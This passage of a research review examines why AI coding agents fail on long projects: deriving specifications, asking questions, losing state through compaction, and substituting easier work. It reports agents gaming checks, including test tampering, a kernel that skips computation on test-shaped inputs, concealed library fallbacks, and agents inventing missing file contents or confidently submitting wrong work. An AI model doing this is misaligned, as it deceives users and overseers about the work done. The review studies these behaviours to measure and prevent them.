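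The other models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M3. Peng and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any version of Claude Fable, and they ran every model at its second-highest reasoning setting. The best agents of late 2026 would probably do better than 14 percent, since the choice of model made a large difference, with scores for partial progress varying about 2.6 times as much between models as between harnesses.

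### Finding the code to change

To see where the agents went wrong, Peng and colleagues compared the files each agent changed with the files the developers had changed. They left out newly created files, which an agent can't find because they don't exist yet. If A is the set of files the agent changed and R is the set the developers changed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

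Precision is the share of the files changed by the agent that the developers also changed. Recall is the share of the files changed by the developers that the agent also changed. If the developers changed 40 files and the agent changed 25, including 20 of the same files, the agent's precision is 80 percent (20 of 25) and its recall is 50 percent (20 of 40).

The real agents showed a similar pattern. Excluding one that often ran out of time, their precision was 64.9 to 80.4 percent, but their recall was 36.9 to 65.0 percent. Most of the files they changed were sensible choices, but they missed many others. Recall was lower for individual functions, at 20.8 to 53.4 percent.

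This happened even though searching and reading code took up 60 percent of the agents' turns before their first complete solution. The agents opened between 46.4 and 86.4 percent of the developers' files, including some they did not then edit. In a system with millions of lines, an agent can read the right file without realising that the proposal affects it.

Many of the changes the agents left out were probably necessary, since all the agents had low recall and nearly all of their solutions failed tests that allow for a different design. Low recall alone wouldn't prove a mistake, because a good alternative to the developers' solution might change fewer files.

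Peng and colleagues also tried to assign causes to the failures, counting each failed task as one unit and dividing it among the problems they found in the run. Of the roughly 93 failures they could analyse for an average agent, they attributed 31 to problems finding the code, 25 to problems editing it, and fewer than 6 to misunderstanding the requirements. Almost all of the 31 came from agents changing some of the affected files and missing others. Plain misreading of a proposal accounted for at most one failure per agent. When agents misunderstood a requirement, they usually misjudged its scope, for example by deciding to deliver only part of it.

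The contrast between missed files and misunderstandings is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. A fixed rule detected missed files by comparing the agent's changes with the developers'. With recall this low, the rule would apply to most failed runs, whether or not the missing files caused the failure. Misunderstandings counted only if another model could cite specific steps as evidence. That model was instructed to be conservative and had no access to some agents' reasoning.

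*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures agents' understanding by comparing their runs with a checked list of what they needed to know before writing code. The agents covered the intent and scope of a request most reliably and did worst on matters closer to the code. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 54.2 percent of the points about code structure, and Codex covered 42.0 percent. So the agents tend to understand what the user wants but miss what it implies for the existing system.

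### Giving agents part of the answer

If deriving the specification is the main obstacle, agents should do much better when somebody else derives it. Peng and colleagues tested this with three agents. To each proposal, they added a file tree from the developers' solution, which shows how its files are arranged, and a list of its interfaces, the functions and classes it provides.

| Agent | Tasks resolved, proposal only | Tasks resolved, with additions | New-behaviour tests passed, proposal only | New-behaviour tests passed, with additions |
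|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 14% | 34% | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% | 28.6% | 56.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

The resolved rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. With the additions, the weakest of the three agents did better than the best of all 28 without them. Peng and colleagues conclude that explicit guidance can remove much of the difficulty, and that agents need to get better at turning a proposal into a specification.

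Even when told which files and functions the solution should contain, Opus 5 in Claude Code failed 66 of 100 tasks, down from 86 without the added guidance. The additions therefore prevented fewer than a quarter of its failures. The improvement on individual tests was larger, with the share that failed dropping by about two-fifths, from 47.3 to 27.3 percent. Missing guidance clearly matters, but these agents usually fail to carry out even a detailed specification in a system this large.

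The additions also contain more than a specification. Many arrangements of files and functions could satisfy a proposal, and the developers had to choose one that worked. An agent that receives the finished arrangement also receives some of their design work, so the gain of 16 to 22 points probably overstates what a purely descriptive specification would achieve. A list of only the existing files that need changes would reveal less of the design, but Peng and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

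Some proposals may also leave out information that no reader could derive. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these details can be in discussion threads and code reviews that the agents never saw. The developers had access to those discussions, and for PEP 617 they had written the code before publishing the proposal. LoLBench therefore doesn't show how well a skilled engineer would do with the proposal alone.

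Hidden tests can also favour one of several reasonable readings of a specification. *TestJack* (2026) examines DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote and reviewed their own task descriptions. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the description omits a requirement that the reference solution meets but most models with passing solutions skip. For two of these tasks, a new test could be written that the reference solution passed and every agent's solution failed, even though the agents followed an equally coherent reading. Peng and colleagues based their tests on the text of the proposals to avoid this problem, but it is hard to rule out across 100 long documents.

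### Asking or guessing

When agents in LoLBench found a gap in a proposal, they had to guess, because they couldn't ask its author as an engineer could. Several other experiments gave agents someone to ask.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had a model write a shorter, vaguer version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. One group of agents got the full issue, a second got the vague version with nobody to ask, and a third got the vague version and could question a simulated user, played by a model that had the full text. Unless the prompt explicitly encouraged questions, the agents didn't ask any and proceeded on their own assumptions.

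When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they resolved up to 74 percent more issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it had achieved with the full text, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent. The agents could also ask which files to change, but this mattered less for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5 percent of issues when it had this information and 37.9 percent when it didn't, compared with 67.2 and 60.8 percent for Sonnet 4. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in other ways, but finding the right file seems to have become a smaller problem for repairs of this size. LoLBench shows that it remains a large problem when a change affects dozens of files.

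All of these models are now old. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing values, such as the text of a warning message, and others were ambiguous requests or contradictions. In one task, the agent had to both preserve tracking information in web links and strip it out, without being told which rule took priority. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, but didn't have to use it.

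When given all the information, the models solved between 67 and 85 percent of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved between 1 and 9 percent. The drop is partly due to the study's design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and a single unresolved gap was enough to fail. An agent with a 35 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four less than 2 percent of the time. The models asked about 24 to 36 percent of the gaps in the programming tasks, which is a better measure of the underlying problem.

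The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and usually acted confidently on a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more often, but only 26 percent of its questions in the programming tasks addressed a real gap in the specification. It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted a solution anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask about gaps in the specification. They rewarded it 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, penalized it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had probably learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

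Another approach is to change the procedure around the model. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) collects a broad set of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On short programming problems, it chose questions better than methods that let the model decide which to ask, which often missed necessary questions. The result held for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When agents know they should ask

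*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and had to question a simulated client before writing any code. It was instructed to clarify the important details and could ask unlimited questions.

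Even so, the agents stopped asking too early. Depending on the model, they had fully uncovered an average of only 33.6 to 53.7 percent of the hidden requirements by the end of the conversation. The simulated client answered only what the agent asked, whereas a real client might volunteer more. The agents could also infer some requirements from the files they had. GPT-6 Astra resolved the most tasks, at 67 percent, followed by Opus 5 at 63 percent and Fable 5.1 at 60 percent. The gaps between these three are small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

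A test of two smaller models under three conditions gives a cleaner version of the comparison in LoLBench. The complete requirements given to the agent describe what the client wants but not how the reference solution works.

| Tasks resolved | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

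Most of the failures in these tasks come from missing information. Asking questions closed about 62 percent of the gap between no information and full information for GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 52 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. The very low scores without questions are partly due to the design, because the hidden details include how the tests will call the program and what output they require. The tasks also involve new, fairly self-contained software, which an agent can usually build once it knows exactly what the client wants. LoLBench's agents had to fit their changes into millions of lines of existing code, and most of their attempts failed even with the additional guidance.

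An agent can understand a requirement and still write code that doesn't meet it. Li and colleagues copied each agent, including its conversation, and asked the copy what the client wanted. When the copy answered correctly, the agent's code passed the matching tests 86 to 91 percent of the time. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed and return an empty result if the data was valid but empty. However, its code first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list, so the program didn't report the error.

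The timing of questions also matters. Some gaps become visible only once work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about in the query tasks fell from 61 to 11 percent. But when Li and colleagues let the two smaller models ask questions throughout the job, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49 to 26 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues' agents could always read the project's files before asking, even when they couldn't yet write code.

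Li and colleagues suggest that when answers keep arriving during coding, an agent may confuse assumptions it has already dropped with the current requirements. Both models also scored lower on questions about what the client wanted, by 13 and 22 points, even though they had more opportunities to ask. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

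## Losing track of state during long runs

The state of an agent's work includes what it has changed, tried and ruled out, and what the task still requires. An agent that confuses a dropped assumption with a current requirement has lost track of that state. For example, an agent might be trying to make a database survive a power cut. After three hours, it has changed the format of the log file. It has also tried writing every change to disk immediately, but ruled that out because it made the database far too slow. It still has to check that the new version opens old data files.

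The project's files contain the new log format, but probably no record of an experiment the agent has undone. The requirement about old data files may appear only in an answer the user gave two hours ago. The agent therefore depends on its context window and its notes for most of its state.

### How an agent loses state

An agent can lose track of a project's state even when the full conversation is still in its context window, because the conversation includes test logs from versions of the code that no longer exist. If the agent has changed the log format twice, the window holds three descriptions of it, and only one is current. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that irrelevant history competes with useful evidence, and that repetition can make an obsolete plan look current.

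Compaction clears out old material, but it also removes information. Of the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, 9.7 percent went through at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 each. The share was 4.5 percent for Claude and 18.4 percent for Codex, which has a shorter context window. A long project may need dozens of compactions.

Because a summary is shorter than the history it replaces, different histories can produce the same summary. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this as

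$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

where H₁ and H₂ are two histories and C is the process that turns a history into a summary. If a later decision depends on a detail that differs between the histories, the summary can't settle it. Suppose that in one history immediate writes made the database too slow, and in the other they damaged its index. Both might become "immediate writes don't work". If the user then says that speed doesn't matter, the agent should go back to immediate writes if they were only slow, but the summary no longer contains the reason.

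The agent also has to write the summary before it knows what it will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor build each new summary on the previous one, because reprocessing the full history every time would take a lot of computation. A detail missing from one summary is therefore missing from all later ones. The agent can reread a file, but it often can't recover the reason for an experiment it has undone.

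An agent can be less likely to check the code when its history is summarized than when old tool output is deleted. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared several kinds of compaction with an unshortened history on SWE-bench Verified. When compaction deleted old tool output and left a visible gap, the agent reopened files it had already read about four to five more times per task than with the unshortened history. With a written summary, it did so only 2.35 more times, and it also opened fewer new files. The agent seems to have worked from the summary's description of the code instead of the code itself.

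A new session starts with even less information. Each of Carlini's compiler agents had only the code and any notes left by earlier sessions. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much information is lost in such notes, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen showed two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player had to work out that two of the lamps displayed the correct settings for the dials. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In a separate chain of eight agents, each played one round and left the next a note of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules.

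All six models learned less as a chain of agents than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Each agent in the chain saw only the previous note and its own round, so it couldn't check an inherited guess against earlier rounds or tell it from a tested conclusion. In one game, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes filled up with guesses about what had ended a round instead of the rule itself.

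### Twenty projects of 40 to 400 hours

Text games are very different from systems work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One, much like Carlini's project, is to write a C compiler in Rust that matches GCC on about 900 programs. Another is to build a chat service that runs on three servers and keeps working when one crashes. Others involve translating software into another programming language, training small models or speeding up a GPU kernel.

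Agents had 2 to 10 hours, and for most projects they could run visible tests as often as they liked. The result depended on stricter hidden tests. Some web applications also had to pass a check by another agent, which tried out the finished product in a browser.

The study tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every project, for a total of 1,300 runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5 percent of the tokens, and most of the rest were re-sent history.

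No combination resolved more than 30 percent of its attempts. In a talk about the benchmark, Desai put the best rate at 26 percent. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced with stronger ones, so these scores don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

Desai and colleagues then examined failed runs from ten of the projects. They excluded crashes and unclear cases, which left 526 failures. GPT-5.5 read each run and its test results and assigned labels, and a fixed rule used those labels to assign each failure one main cause.

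| Main cause | What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | The agent submitted code that was wrong or didn't build | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | The agent ran out of time without a clean submission | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent tried to pass the checks without doing the work | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent stopped before it had finished | 40 | 7.6% |
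| Poor self-verification | The agent's own tests were too weak to reveal the fault | 21 | 4.0% |

One agent stopped working on the C compiler when it passed 778 of the 780 visible tests, although a submission had to pass all of them. Another, which was extending an interpreter, passed all 34,212 of its own checks and submitted with full confidence, but those checks had accepted some invalid programs that the official tests required the interpreter to reject. The number of timeouts may partly reflect the study's design, because Desai and colleagues didn't tell the agents how long they had.

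In 524 of the 526 failures (99.6 percent), GPT-5.5 also flagged a weakness in the agent's testing. Better testing might have exposed many of the faults before submission. But because the flag applies to nearly every failure, it can't explain why one run timed out and another stopped early. GPT-5.5 read only failed runs, so it is also unclear how many successful agents tested their work just as poorly.

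A separate audit covered all 1,300 runs. In 13.8 percent, the agent attempted at least one shortcut, such as tampering with the tests, and in 10.2 percent it submitted work that contained one. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned credit. The true rates could be higher because the audit could only find shortcuts that left a trace.

None of the five categories is called loss of state. GPT-5.5 could choose "context loss or requirement drift" from an initial list of 14 labels, but Desai and colleagues merged these into the five and don't report how often the model chose that label. An agent that lost track could be counted in almost any row of the table. It might write code for an outdated requirement, repeat the same work until time ran out, or stop because it had forgotten part of the task. The study therefore has only indirect evidence about state, from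 patterns in the agents' tool calls and token use.

### Repeated calls and compacted runs

In an open-source harness called Terminus 2, 32 percent of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4 percent in Claude Code. One agent in Terminus 2 made the same call 877 times in a row. In three of the five main harnesses, pass rates fell steadily as streaks of identical calls got longer. They dropped from 41.9 to 3.2 percent in Claude Code, and from just over 10 percent to zero in Kimi's and Google's harnesses.

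This could be because agents forget what they have done, but there are other possible explanations. Running the same test command after every edit is sensible, yet those calls count as repeats. When Desai and colleagues counted only clear waste, such as rereading the same file or making an edit that changes nothing, every harness wasted between 6 and 18 percent of its calls, a much narrower range. The harnesses also ran different models. Claude Code ran only Claude, while Terminus 2 ran seven models from different companies.

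Rereading can also use many extra tokens without harming the result. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared six configurations over 144 trials, all of which passed every test. The least efficient configuration took in 12.8 times as many tokens as the most efficient, mainly because it kept fetching the same content.

Long streaks may be a result of failure as well as a cause. Zhao and colleagues examined what agents did after the point where, in hindsight, a run could no longer be saved. In 15 percent of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach, for a median of 17 more steps. In another 24 percent, it kept repairing the wrong problem. Long streaks would therefore be more common in failed runs even if the agent had forgotten nothing.

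The starkest figure in SWE-Marathon concerns compaction. Terminus 2 summarised the history in 71 of the runs that received a score, and none of the 71 passed. Of the runs without a summary, 8.9 percent passed. If each of the 71 had had an independent 8.9 percent chance of passing, the probability that all would fail is

$$(1 - 0.089)^{71} \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.1 percent. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation.

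This doesn't show that compaction caused the failures, because the calculation assumes that the 71 runs were otherwise like the rest. Harder tasks take longer, and long runs fill the window. Suppose the 71 runs were all attempts at tasks that agents pass only 1 percent of the time. The chance that all of them would fail is then 0.99 to the power of 71, or about 49 percent, even if compaction did no harm. An agent whose commands and tests keep failing also fills its window faster, because failures produce a lot of output.

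Three of the seven models in Terminus 2 also had context windows of roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens instead of a million, so the harness probably had to compact their runs sooner. Attempts by the same model at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes 71 failures less surprising than the formula implies. A proper test would pause many runs at the same point, compact a random half, and let all of them continue.

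Smaller experiments that controlled compaction found less damage. *RevengeBench* (2026) has agents work out how a game-playing program behaves by experimenting on it. With GPT-5, two levels of compaction cut costs by 11 to 22 percent, and results were as good as or better than with the full history. The comparison covered only three target programs, with two runs of each per condition.

In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents did worse on search tasks but better on coding tasks as compaction came later in a run, although the history to summarise got longer in both. A likely reason is that a coding agent's progress partly survives in the project's files, while a searching agent has only its history. Later compaction may also leave less of the task to do afterwards. The coding histories averaged at most 5,500 tokens, so they provide little evidence about runs that last for hours.

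### What happens when a fact is missing

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the loss of information more directly, by withholding facts from agents and then supplying them. An edit to one file is often correct only if it agrees with something elsewhere, such as the name of a setting or the format a test expects. The agent may have that fact in its context window, or the model may know it from training. The researchers call the number of facts available from neither source coherence debt:

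$$D(e) = \left| C_e \setminus (R \cup K) \right|$$

Here e is an edit, Cₑ is the set of facts it depends on, R is the set of facts in the context window, and K is the set of facts the model learned in training. If an edit depends on five facts, with three in the window and a fourth learned in training, the debt is one.

The researchers invented four software libraries so that the models couldn't rely on their training, then asked the models to update code from one version to the next. Without the old code or the list of changes, models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 trials. When the prompt contained both, they met at least 9 in 299 of 300 trials. This shows that the missing information caused the failures, not the difficulty of the edits.

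Another experiment used eight made-up values, with four tests depending on each. As the researchers removed two, four, six and then all eight values, the median number of passing tests fell from 32 to 24, 16, 8 and 0. Agents lost exactly the work that depended on the missing values. The decline was this even partly because the eight parts of the task didn't depend on one another. In a program like the Linux kernel, where many parts do, one missing fact could make the whole system fail.

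Agents could still use facts that stayed in the context window. The researchers stated 16 rules and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, even after about 140,000 tokens. Placing a fact 128,000 characters from the edit instead of right next to it also made no measurable difference. These results are evidence against agents gradually forgetting what is far back in the window, and suggest that removing information from it is the greater danger. They don't rule out problems when old material is misleading or when the window is several times as full.

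Agents seldom stop working when a fact is missing. When the researchers withheld all eight values, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials and Claude Fable in six of eight. Codex with GPT-5 never reported it and confidently gave a wrong solution each time. Claude Haiku sometimes created the missing files and made up their contents. A harness could supply a lost fact when an agent reports it missing, but many agents don't.

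The researchers couldn't show that the same mechanism explains failures in real projects. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many of the files related to each edit had recently been read by the agent. The count predicted success no better than chance. The models may already know these popular projects from training, or the measure may be too crude, since it only followed explicit imports.

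### Where failed runs first go wrong

Zhao and colleagues found that agents make their decisive mistakes early, which suggests that they don't fail mainly because they lose information over time. In the 1,184 failed runs studied, which had a median length of 27 steps, half of the agents had made the decisive error by step 7. Half of the runs could no longer be recovered by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

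In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. Its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message, and from the second step on, the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong place because of this false assumption, not because it had forgotten anything. Nothing revealed the mistake until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not part of any project.

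False beliefs of this kind were the most common cause of failure. In 30.7 percent of failed runs, the decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption. In 24.0 percent, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge, and in 14.9 percent it ignored or forgot a requirement stated in the task. Forgetting a requirement is loss of state, but this last category also covers ignoring one. The models date from 2025 and the tasks were short, so the figures may not hold ten hours into a large build.

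In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, 69.5 percent of runs never reached a solution. In 38.5 percent, the agent never noticed the mistake. In 84.1 percent of the failed repair and command-line runs, the last step looked correct.

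Mistakes tended to follow one another. In software repairs, agents got 3.0 percent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. Wrong steps cluster in difficult runs, so some of this gap would exist even if no mistake led to another. But the share of mistakes that judges classed as new, rather than consequences of an earlier one, also fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. About 43 percent of the failed runs, however, went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, and loss of state could more easily explain these.

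Good feedback made up for much of what the agents missed. In software repairs, they overlooked their first mistake 76 percent of the time but still solved 72 percent of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the problem. In command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent. A test suite records what the task still requires, and the agent can rerun it no matter how much of its history it has lost.

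Agents can also undo correct work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 914 failed repairs in which the agent had edited the right functions but the final code was wrong. In 39.7 percent of these, the agent had apparently reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged it.

That figure combines two patterns. In 29.1 percent of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived, though they may all have been wrong. In another 10.6 percent of the failures, or 97 runs, an earlier edit resembled the reference solution and a later one overwrote or corrupted it. Five of the 97 earlier edits matched the reference exactly, and another 25 came close.

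Collapse rose from 21.7 percent in the shortest quarter of runs to 63.7 percent in the longest. Almost all of the increase came from repeated editing, which itself makes a run longer. Overwriting a nearly correct edit was equally common in short and long runs, so a crowded context window doesn't explain the overwriting.

### What notes and checkpoints recover

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) provide the best measurements of handoff notes in coding. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks and had another agent take over. The successor always received the task description and the half-finished code. Depending on the condition, it also received the first agent's full log, free-form notes, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table gives the share of takeovers that solved the task and the median number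 of events, which include both the successor's actions and their results.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Code and full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Code and free-form notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

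Notes reduced the work for all three models, by 20 to 46 percent, and the full log reduced it by more than half. The effect on solutions was smaller, and with notes only Devstral's improvement was statistically significant. Notes with fixed fields did no better overall than free-form notes. Agents without notes needed the most events when the interruption came just after the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond. At that point the code contained the new edit but no record of the test failure that explained it.

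The solution rates in the table overstate how well the successors did, because in 61 of the 181 cases the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where the work was simply unfinished, successors that received only the code finished between 13.6 and 23.6 percent of the tasks. With the kind of handoff that helped each model most, they finished between 23.6 and 28.2 percent. The tests used three small open models and only one handoff per task.

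A long project involves many handoffs, and Liu's games suggest that most of the resulting loss comes from repeated summarising. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, it did as well as the single agent. Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let the writer of each note read the complete record. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of what the chain had lost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of facts about a game that the notes contained rose from 24 to 47 percent.

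Better instructions made little difference, whether Liu asked writers to include their evidence, revise the note they had inherited, or keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. For a coding agent, the lesson would be to save the full log outside the context window and rewrite the progress file from it, instead of updating the previous version. Liu tested this simple form of external memory only in games, with records short enough to read in full. The log of a ten-hour build might not fit in the window, so the agent would have to search it and could miss important details.

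There is less evidence about progress files in large builds. Carlini's agents kept detailed notes for two weeks, but he didn't report a comparison with agents that kept none. Mohammadi and colleagues found that an outdated file can do harm. They gave agents a project whose code followed good conventions, sometimes with a written standard. Agents made the better choice every time when the standard agreed with the code, and 33 percent of the time when there was no standard. When the standard called for a worse practice, they followed it every time, even though the code showed a better one. These files contained coding conventions, not progress notes, but an agent may well trust an outdated conclusion in its notes the same way.

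Some agents overwrite good work, so Kim and colleagues propose a checkpoint that saves an edit once it passes the available tests. They resubmitted the five edits that had matched the reference solution, and all five passed. This was almost guaranteed, since the edits were identical to a solution already known to pass. The result shows that the agents had thrown away correct code, but not that a checkpoint would have saved it, because a working system would have to recognise the right version without seeing the reference solution or the hidden tests.

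Rahman and colleagues tried to find mistakes automatically. None of six leading models could identify the first mistake in more than a third of the repair or command-line runs, so the researchers trained a small model, Scout, to do this. When Scout chose the most promising of five finished attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing from about three attempts raised it from 75.6 to 78.0 percent. In these tests, Scout picked a run that had gone better but didn't restore anything the agents had lost. This method requires paying for several complete runs.

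## Replacing a hard requirement with an easier one

An agent can keep track of a requirement and still deliver something easier. An agent asked to write a new storage engine for a database might wrap an existing one instead, and the result might work well enough that nobody inspects the code. Such an easier substitute is called a fallback. A reviewer can't tell from the finished code alone whether a fallback was a sensible choice or a deception, because that depends on what the instruction ruled out and what the agent told the user.

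| Case | Did the instruction forbid it? | Did the agent tell the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed fallback | No | Either way | The user wants any fast, correct program, and the agent calls an existing library |
| Disclosed fallback | Yes | Yes | The user wants new code, and the agent calls the library and reports that it did |
| Concealed fallback | Yes | No | The agent calls the library and reports that it wrote new code |
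| Reward hacking | Yes, at least implicitly | Usually not | The agent's code gives right answers only on the test cases |

The two questions don't fully separate a concealed fallback from reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. A hidden library call is both if the tests are meant to show that the agent can write the code itself. The difference still matters to the user, because a library gives right answers on any input, while code that fits only the test cases is useless on other inputs. The C compiler's call to GCC for its boot code counts as a disclosed fallback only because Carlini reported it.

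### Calling PyTorch instead of writing a kernel

GPU kernels are clear examples because a library version usually exists already. PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, can multiply matrices and do the other common steps of a neural network by calling kernels that specialists have tuned. A company may still want a new kernel because it needs more speed or needs the code in a particular language. An agent can answer that request with a function that passes its input to PyTorch and returns the result.

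The usual check compares the agent's function with a reference implementation that also calls PyTorch:

```
for each test input x:
    expected = reference(x)
    actual   = submission(x)
    fail if expected and actual differ by more than the tolerance
```

If the submission calls the same PyTorch function as the reference, the check compares that function with itself. The results agree for every input, so more test inputs can't expose the substitution.

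*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 30 operations, in 440 input sizes, taken from records of Alibaba's production systems. The agents had to write the operations in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training data. A submission was correct if it matched the PyTorch reference on five sets of random inputs. The researchers also measured how much of the GPU's time went to code written in FlyDSL, which the output check could not show.

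| Model | Correct | GPU time in FlyDSL | Failures out of 440 | Failures with wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 46 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 68 | 48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 76 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 175 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 288 | 55 |

The percentages weight all 30 operations equally, and the failures are plain counts. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations fully right, but FlyDSL accounted for more than half of the GPU time in only 10 operations, so at least 13 of the correct ones ran mainly on something else. The same was true of at least 12 of Qwen's 23 correct operations and at least 12 of DeepSeek's 18. The recurring substitutes, which Yang and colleagues don't count separately, were PyTorch functions, ready-made kernels from the chip's vendor, and kernels in a different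 language from the one requested.

Opus 4.7 relied on substitutes least. FlyDSL dominated 26 of its operations, and it got 24 operations fully right. But it also passed one operation only by using a fallback, and that operation accounts for about a tenth of the GPU time the benchmark represents.

The study's failure counts include none of these fallbacks, which are among the 1,957 of 2,640 submissions that passed the checks. Of the 683 that failed, 365 never compiled, 257 (37.6 percent) ran but returned wrong numbers, and 61 crashed or took too long.

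Yang and colleagues don't quote their prompt or record what the agents said about their work, so readers can't tell which fallbacks the agents disclosed and which they concealed. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then.

### Code that works only on the test inputs

More test inputs do help against the other kind of shortcut. KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 kernel problems, and its standard tests use random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Because the test inputs contain no negative numbers, the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 submitted a program that skipped the calculation whenever the input had the same dimensions as the test inputs, so the program appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It contained a proper kernel for inputs of any other size,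 so the shortcut is unlikely to have been an innocent mistake.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a test that catches it. The test runs each kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions that the models hadn't seen, with the numbers tripled, divided by 100, or switched from positive to negative. Seven models each had five independent tries at every problem, with no chance to revise.

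On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed with the original inputs but failed with altered ones. The paper's headline figure of 11.6 percent includes 29 of these problems and excludes the six that a timing change also affected. Of the 35 problems, 26 were among the 100 that involve a single operation.

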